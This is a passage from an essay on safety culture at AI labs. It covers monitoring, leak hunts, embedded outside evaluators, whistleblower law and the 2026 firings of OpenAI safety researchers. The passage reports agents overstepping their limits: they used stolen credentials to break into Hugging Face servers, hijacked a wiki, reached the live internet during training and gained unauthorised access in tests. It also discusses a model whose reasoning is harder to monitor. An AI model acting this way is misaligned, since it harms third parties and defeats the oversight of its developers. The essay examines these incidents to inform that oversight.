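The demand for perfect scores meant that commanders could no longer use the scores to tell officers who knew the procedures from those who had seen the answers. An AI lab could create the same pressure by judging teams on whether their evaluation results are perfect.

The scandal also shows how badly the exposure formula can fail when people share an interest in silence. If each of 90 officers had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the cheating, there would have been about a 60% chance that at least one did. But the officers trained and worked together, and many had something to hide, so their decisions were unlikely to be independent. A bounty with immunity might well have persuaded one of them to talk.

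Scrutiny was only partly to blame. The officers could share answers because nobody supervised the tests closely enough, and stricter supervision would have caught some of them. But it would not have removed the fear that led competent officers to cheat. The commanders watched the results very closely but had little idea how their crews were producing them.

### Flight data from every flight

Airlines monitor pilots constantly and still get them to report mistakes. A modern airliner records hundreds or thousands of measurements, including its speed, height and engine settings. In a flight-data monitoring programme, the airline copies these records after every flight and uses software to search them for unusual events.

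A plane coming in to land, for example, should be at a steady speed and rate of descent by a set height above the runway. If it is still too fast, the pilots should normally abandon the landing and try again. The software flags landings where they continued, even if nobody on board noticed anything wrong. A gust of wind may explain a single case. If many crews arrive too fast at the same airport, air traffic control's instructions may be the cause, and the airline can try to get them changed.

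American airlines run these programmes voluntarily, while European rules require them for large airliners. The FAA promises not to use data from an approved programme to punish an airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines usually make similar agreements with their pilots' unions. Analysts see records that don't name the crew, and only a few people, called gatekeepers, can find out who was flying. A gatekeeper is often a pilot chosen by the union, who can call the crew in confidence to ask what happened.

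The flight recorder can show that a plane was too fast, but not that the captain was tired or had misunderstood the controller. A pilot can explain this in a report to NASA or to the airline's own scheme. In terms of the formula, recording raises *v*, the share of problems the airline can find for itself, without greatly reducing *w*, the share of the rest that pilots volunteer.

This shows that monitoring and trust can coexist, although it doesn't prove that monitoring increases trust. Pilots accept monitoring because of the agreements, which their unions are strong enough to enforce. They are much less willing to accept cameras. The largest American pilots' union has long opposed video recording in the cockpit, partly because it fears employers and lawyers would misuse the footage. A similar fear led the New Zealand pilots whom Dekker describes to disable their voice recorders.

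An AI lab could keep similar records of its training runs and tests. Software could compare new training data with the safety questions and alert the evaluation team to any match. The lab would then learn about the leaked questions even if the engineer who found them said nothing. Safety analysts could study the alerts without seeing names, and a gatekeeper chosen by the staff could ask the people involved for an explanation.

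In a lab, recording what systems do is harder to separate from watching people. Most actions on a computer system are linked to somebody's account, so a log of changes to the training data is also a log of what each engineer did. Managers could use it to find a faulty filter or to build a case against the engineer who wrote the filter. Staff will judge the log by how managers use it, so a lab needs to agree limits on that use before an embarrassing incident tempts somebody to ignore them.

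### Leak hunts and tracking software at AI companies

AI companies have tightened security since the start of 2025, mainly to protect their secrets. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted sensitive projects to approved staff, added fingerprint scans to some rooms and kept its most valuable systems off the internet. Staff could discuss a project in shared areas only after checking that everyone present had clearance. These restrictions make theft harder, but they also mean fewer colleagues can notice a mistake or help an engineer who is unsure about a result.

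AI companies also watch their staff directly. Meta said in February 2025 that it had fired about 20 employees for leaking confidential information. That July, Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had told its chatbot trainers to install tracking software on their personal computers. After some objected, xAI let them wait for a company laptop. The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security staff use a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. They give it a news article, and it searches internal documents, emails and Slack messages for the likely source.

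That last report relies on an unnamed source. If it is accurate, the search covers the same messages in which engineers ask each other whether a test result looks odd. OpenAI may only want to know who spoke to a journalist, but staff can't be sure what else a search will turn up. They may worry more since the company's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

Leak hunts can also cast suspicion on many innocent people. Suppose five people at a lab of 5,000 are passing secrets to outsiders, and a tool flags four of them along with 1% of everyone else. The security team has about 54 suspects, about 50 of them innocent. Investigators can clear most of the innocent people by looking more closely, but all 50 may learn that their employer suspected them. A tool that looks for contact with regulators or safety groups would also tend to flag the people most likely to raise a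 legitimate concern.

These companies don't publish figures on internal reports, so none of this shows that their staff have stopped reporting problems. A responsible lab also needs security, since a stolen model could be dangerous in anyone's hands. A lab can reduce the harm to candour by keeping the security team separate from the people who receive safety reports, and by forbidding investigators to use what they find to punish honest mistakes.

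### Outsiders in the building

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company developing the model, including whether its monitoring covers everything and how it responds to warning signs. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, would benefit from more access, but it is right that nobody can judge a company's procedures by testing only its model.

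In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic says it encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and how its models are built.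 METR can publicly criticise these redactions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls "embedded assessors". Their access is narrower and varies by organisation.

| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator gets | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with broad access to internal tools and staff | Narrow redactions, but no veto |
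| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and researchers | Redactions of confidential information, and whether to confirm what staff have told Apollo |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models, internal alignment tests and safety documents | Approval of Transluce's staff, redactions, and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models |
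| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope of METR's access, which at first covers only that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Access to study the internal workings of models | Use of the findings, which are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The evaluators have some ways of resisting pressure. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the group takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which access requests the company refused. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

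These rights matter because companies do redact important material. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, under terms that let the company remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers know about these redactions only because METR had the right to disclose them. Under an earlier arrangement, Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in their review of one of the company's risk reports. Anthropic did not use that power and made no redactions.

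Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". By 4 December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

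Letting in outsiders also gives thieves more people to target. In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained no sensitive information, and it treated both incidents as near misses.

### Would staff confide in them?

The engineer with the leaked test questions might turn to an outside evaluator if the manager is part of the problem. The evaluator has no launch date to meet, can't fire the engineer, understands the problem, and may be able to make it public.

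Anthropic's arrangement should make this conversation easier. By encouraging staff to talk to METR, the company has told them that doing so is part of their job and not a leak. But METR lacks a bank examiner's legal powers to demand information. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time.

Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. But people often find it easier to admit a mistake to somebody they know, so these ties could encourage candour. They could also make it harder for an evaluator to publish what a friend has confided.

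OpenAI's rules make it harder for staff to confide in Apollo. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, so an engineer who is afraid of the company would have to let it know before explaining the problem. Apollo also can't publish anything from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This second rule guards against publishing rumours, and Apollo can say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But it also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of information that staff are most likely to have and documents are least likely to contain.

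There is little evidence yet on whether staff will confide in embedded evaluators. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees during its 11-week study. Those interviews were about the pace of research, so they don't show whether anyone would volunteer a mistake that METR hadn't asked about. Like NASA, embedded evaluators have no power to punish the people who confide in them, but names are harder to protect when everyone works in the same building. METR's team also uses laptops issued by Anthropic, so the company could probably find out who had messaged the team.

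## What has happened when AI lab staff raised problems

An employee who confides in an outside evaluator may have no legal protection for doing so. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who says existing law protects California whistleblowers from dismissal only when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, and not when they go to a private organisation or the press. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so California's law matters most for their staff.

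### What the laws protect

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

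SB 53 protects employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a law, but it covers only those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who prepares training data and finds leaked test questions may not qualify, and a worthless test doesn't in itself endanger 50 people. If the manager releases the model anyway and the company publicly cites the test as evidence that the model is safe, a member of the safety team who reported the cover-up would have a much better claim to protection, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

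Large developers must also give these employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send the person who made a report monthly updates, and tell its officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

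In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. The AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may be a breach. Workers can go straight to the authorities, and to the press if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger. An engineer in San Francisco would normally have to rely on American law instead.

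The main US federal bill is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. Congress has not passed it. It would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would cover employees and contractors whether or not they work on safety, so the engineer with the leaked questions would at least be eligible.

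| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Does it protect reports of lawful but dangerous conduct? | Does it offer a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, if safety staff report a specific danger of catastrophe | No |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | In force | Partly, if the conduct defeats the purpose of the rules | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Before Congress | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | No |
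| Companies' own policies | Voluntary, and the company can change them | It depends on the policy and who interprets it | No |

A lab employee who reports a danger might still earn an existing whistleblower reward if the danger also involved an offence that the reward covers. For instance, the SEC could pay someone who proved that a lab had misled its investors about safety.

Whistleblower laws forbid a company from punishing someone for making a report, but not for a mistake that the report reveals. An engineer who admits to writing a faulty filter could still lose a promotion because of the filter. None of these laws gives lab staff anything like the immunity that pilots get for reporting an inadvertent violation to NASA.

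Company policies could fill this gap. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns bans retaliation and gives staff an anonymous hotline. But like Anthropic's promises and the laws, it offers less reassurance to someone whose own mistake caused the problem.

### The "Right to Warn"

Until 2024, some staff who left OpenAI could lose a lot of money by criticising it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI (AI that can match people at most kinds of work). According to *OpenAI Exodus* (2024), he gave up shares worth 85% of his family's net worth to avoid signing an agreement not to disparage the company. He was still bound by a confidentiality agreement.

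In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened in its exit documents to cancel shares that departing staff had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. The company then released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. Until then, departing staff had stood to keep a large sum by staying quiet. An ordinary whistleblower reward might not have covered what someone in Kokotajlo's position stood to lose by speaking out.

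The following month, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* (2024). All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

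VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* (2024) includes the full letter, in which the signatories asked companies to make four promises. Companies would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that employees had already earned. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and they would support a culture of open criticism. They would also not retaliate against people who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated.

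SB 53 has since met part of this demand by protecting staff who report dangers that break no law and by requiring anonymous reporting channels. But it doesn't protect disclosures to independent organisations or the public.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticised the letter's signatories for calling OpenAI reckless without giving many details. Confidentiality agreements may explain some of this, because people can't describe a secret danger without disclosing confidential information. The letter is therefore good evidence that some staff felt prevented from speaking, but it didn't help outsiders much in judging whether their concerns were right.

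Senator Warren and Representative Trahan requested information about OpenAI's whistleblower protections to see whether the federal government needed to step in. Senators also noted, in a letter from Senator Schatz's office, that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and provide channels for reporting concerns, and they asked whether OpenAI did the same.

That spring OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher, over an alleged leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) reports that Aschenbrenner's account also mentions an internal memo he had written and his refusal to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign, but warns that this is only one side of the story. The case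 closely resembles the 2026 dispute at OpenAI, in which the company also accused safety researchers of sharing information and the researchers believed it had other motives.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 September 2026, The Information published an article about security concerns over Astra, a new OpenAI model. Astra reportedly uses a design that improves its performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. Researchers can look for signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, so a model that reveals less of it is harder to monitor.

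OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to find the source, according to Free Press Journal, which relies partly on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. In September its security team called in Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It asked them to unlock their personal phones and then show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside OpenAI, and fired them on 1 October.

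The Straits Times noted in *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) that the three employees had regularly posted about AI safety in the weeks before they were fired. OpenAI fired them two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that commits AI companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch and his co-authors regard this as hypocrisy. US Representative Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers.

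The table combines each researcher's account of what OpenAI told them, drawn from Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, ABC News and Koch.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
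| Mikita Balesni | The company's own investigation of the breach, and a commitment between companies to keep AI models open to monitoring | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details from material before sharing it |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She accessed an executive's email | She opened it by accident and reported it |

On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI. They denied being the source for the article on Astra, and said they believed their contacts with outsiders had been part of their jobs. They wrote that communications about the firings were making current employees "afraid to speak". Balesni wrote separately that he thought OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang told colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could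 be fired next, "without being told why".

OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said it had never fired anyone for either. It also said the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed. OpenAI called the outcome sad, praised their willingness to challenge ideas, and said it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust".

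A company in OpenAI's position has good reasons to control information. Details of a frontier model's design could help a competitor or a hostile government, so the company can't let each employee decide which outsiders to trust with them. If staff discuss such details in disappearing messages, the company can't check what they revealed. Nolan cites Bloomberg reporting that at least some of the information in this case concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. An outsider doesn't necessarily need that information to understand a safety problem.

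The threat of espionage was also real. In October OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and police have arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting it. But that threat doesn't establish what these researchers did. People use disappearing messages to protect ordinary privacy as well as to hide misconduct, and Korbak could hardly have helped METR without telling it anything sensitive.

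Both sides could be partly right if the three broke a rule that OpenAI enforces more strictly against its critics. To test this, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI had treated employees who shared similar information for other reasons, such as to recruit a researcher or impress an investor. If it had usually just warned them, the dismissals would look like punishment for safety work. If it had fired them too, OpenAI's account would be much more credible.

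The law may offer the researchers little help even if their motives were good. Bullock knew of no law that would protect disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He also said he couldn't judge the firings without knowing what the researchers had shared and with whom. Anyone can call themselves a safety organisation, so protecting disclosures to all of them would make it easy to excuse a leak. But the law could protect disclosures to a short list of approved evaluators with secure systems. Without such protection, staff have to rely on the company to tell them what they may discuss with the evaluators it invites in, and to stick to that.

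The researchers also wrote in the letter that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. That work continued, and METR was among the four evaluators that OpenAI announced in November, although its access initially covered only one training run.

### The executive's email

Wang's case is the closest thing in the public record to a test of how a lab treats someone who reports their own mistake. She says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but nobody did.

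If all she then did was open one email by accident and report it within minutes, her mistake was a human error that the IT department's failure made possible. Under David Marx's version of just culture, OpenAI should have reassured her, removed the access and checked whether other staff still had access they no longer needed. Firing her would have taught everyone else not to report such mistakes.

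But OpenAI may know more. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three employees, including a number of violations. It has not published the specifics, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the violations concern Wang. Investigators might see a pattern in three people who each broke one rule, even if none of them did anything repeatedly.

A just-culture review would need answers to several questions, and OpenAI probably has records that could settle most of them.

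| Question | Where a reviewer could look |
|---|---|
| When did Wang ask for her access to end, and what happened to the request? | IT department's records |
| Did she open one email or several, and did she copy or forward anything? | Email logs |
| How soon did she report it, and what did she say? | Her report and the time she sent it |
| Had OpenAI told her what to do about access she no longer needed? | Policies and training records |
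| Could a colleague with the same access easily have made the same mistake? | Interviews with other recruiters and programme managers |
| What other violations does OpenAI attribute to Wang herself? | The investigation file |
| How has OpenAI treated other people who opened private email by accident? | Personnel records |

The email logs are the most important evidence for judging her claim that it was an accident. They would support her claim if she had opened a single email for four seconds, but not if she had opened twenty emails about the Astra leak over several days. Even then, reviewers would need to judge her prompt report separately from any other misconduct. Admitting to one accident shouldn't protect someone from punishment for unrelated violations, but the company shouldn't hold the admission against them when it punishes those violations.

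OpenAI may have withheld the details because of privacy, possible lawsuits or the need to protect its secrets. It could still give its file on the dismissals to a reviewer who took no part in them and publish that person's conclusions. It could also tell staff which kinds of behaviour led to the firings without discussing individuals. For now, an employee who accidentally opens the wrong file has to guess whether reporting it would be safe. Employees can't calculate the chance that a report will backfire, so they are likely to judge it from cases like Wang's. After OpenAI's demand to see private chats, even staff who never contact a journalist may stop putting worries about a model in writing.

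### How the 2026 agent incidents came to light

In July, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers in search of information they needed for a task, according to ABC News. In a letter published by Representative Casar's office, members of Congress complained that OpenAI had failed to detect the breach for several days and had not released the relevant logs. Staff who didn't know about the breach during those days could not have reported it, however much they trusted their managers.

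Other incidents followed or came to light in the next few months.

| Incident | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI then disclosed its agents' role |
| OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki | Outside researchers revealed it |
| OpenAI's agents were involved in incidents at an Australian Medicare site and US government websites | The New York Times reported on them in late September |
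| OpenAI's agents targeted the Australian government a second time | OpenAI disclosed it after alerting more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity" |
| An OpenAI agent reached the live internet during training on 20 September | OpenAI disclosed it and paused some of its work |
| Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access during cybersecurity tests | Anthropic disclosed three incidents after reviewing its own tests |

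The German case is the most damaging to OpenAI's record on disclosure. Nolan reports that OpenAI had known about the hijacked wiki for months. The company has admitted that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

Disclosure seems to have become faster later, perhaps because more people were watching. By the start of October, California's attorney general had sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission was examining safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's review shows that a company can find and publish its own failures without an outsider exposing them first, although another company's public incident prompted the review.

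No company in these cases has publicly credited an employee's report with revealing the problem. This is weak evidence that internal reporting failed. If an engineer notices a gap in a test environment and a manager closes it the same day, there is usually no incident to announce. The public record therefore leaves out most successes. It also leaves out problems that staff noticed but never mentioned, and nobody knows which group is larger.

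### Warnings that went nowhere

Months before OpenAI's agents escaped, two employees emailed top executives that they were worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The New York Times saw the messages, and The Straits Times carried its story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

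The emails are stronger evidence than recollections would be, because the employees wrote them before the breach. They don't prove that better monitoring would have prevented it. Executives at a large company receive many warnings, and the ones that later prove right make the news. Still, the employees warned of the kind of failure that followed, and the executives reportedly rejected the warning because of the schedule rather than any flaw in the argument.

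This case is evidence against the view that trust is enough. The two employees were willing to take their concern to the top of the company, as advocates of psychological safety want. The process failed later, when managers had to act on the concern, so making it safer to speak up would not have changed the release date.

A bounty might not have helped either, because it would have required a proven violation, and running a test with too little monitoring was probably not illegal. A bounty might have helped if the law had required labs to monitor such tests, because the employees would then have had a clear offence to report and evidence that executives knew about it. Without a reward, they could still have gone to the attorney general under SB 53 if they worked on safety and could show that the danger was specific and substantial, which would have been difficult before the agents had attacked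 anyone.

Older complaints seem to have followed a similar course. Some OpenAI staff were raising concerns internally about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Several former employees said they were not surprised when the company disclosed that it had found the recording device. These accounts are weaker evidence than the emails because they come from unnamed people looking back. But if they are accurate, OpenAI was slow to act on security warnings from staff who had an interest in protecting its secrets.

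People who think nobody will listen can also leave. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence in the company, and Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, later resigned publicly. A resignation can draw attention to a danger without the legal risk of leaking documents, and it is hard for managers to ignore. But it also removes someone who cares about the problem from where they could watch it most closely. If the employee's confidentiality agreement still applies, the public may learn that they were worried but not exactly why.

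### Who distrusts whom

In most of these disputes between staff and managers, at least one side distrusted the other. Former OpenAI employees feared that the company would take their shares. Executives suspected safety researchers of leaking, and the researchers suspected that the company wanted to silence them. OpenAI and its critics also mean different things by "trust". When OpenAI says it needs a high degree of trust, it means it must be able to rely on staff to protect its information. The three researchers want staff to be able to rely on the company not to punish them for disagreeing.

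These cases show no sign of colleagues informing on each other for money, although staff who did so would be unlikely to advertise it. The researchers who lost their jobs wrote a joint letter, as the 13 signatories had done two years earlier. Sharing a fear of management may make people trust each other more. These cases therefore don't test Quinn's prediction that bounties would make labs safer by spreading suspicion among staff. They show only that labs can have serious trust problems before anyone offers a bounty.

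A bounty could affect this kind of distrust by giving staff some power over managers who ignore them, provided the managers had broken a clear rule. It would also give managers another reason to search phones and restrict access. OpenAI was willing to look through private messages after one suspected leak, and a lab would probably search more often if employees could earn millions by exposing it.

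Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from one company, OpenAI. It may treat its staff worse than other labs do, or it may employ more people who are willing to complain in public. Google DeepMind appears in this history only through two signatures on the 2024 letter. That could mean that its staff trust their managers, fear them too much to speak, or have had less to complain about.

No lab is known to publish how many internal reports it receives, how many come from people reporting their own mistakes, or what happens to those people afterwards. Without these figures, three dismissals are hard to interpret. If staff at a lab raised 300 concerns in a year, three dismissals would mean that 1% of concerns led to someone losing their job, but if staff raised only six, it would be half. Outsiders and most employees would see the same three dismissals in both cases.

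There appears to be no public survey measuring how afraid staff at the frontier labs are to raise concerns, based on a representative sample. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists anonymous surveys as one way to tell whether staff are comfortable raising concerns, but companies that run them can keep the results private. Letters and resignations are a poor substitute because they come from people who have decided to speak, which the most frightened employees are the least likely to do.

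From 2027, California's SB 53 requires the state's attorney general to publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. The annual report won't include concerns that staff raise only inside their companies.
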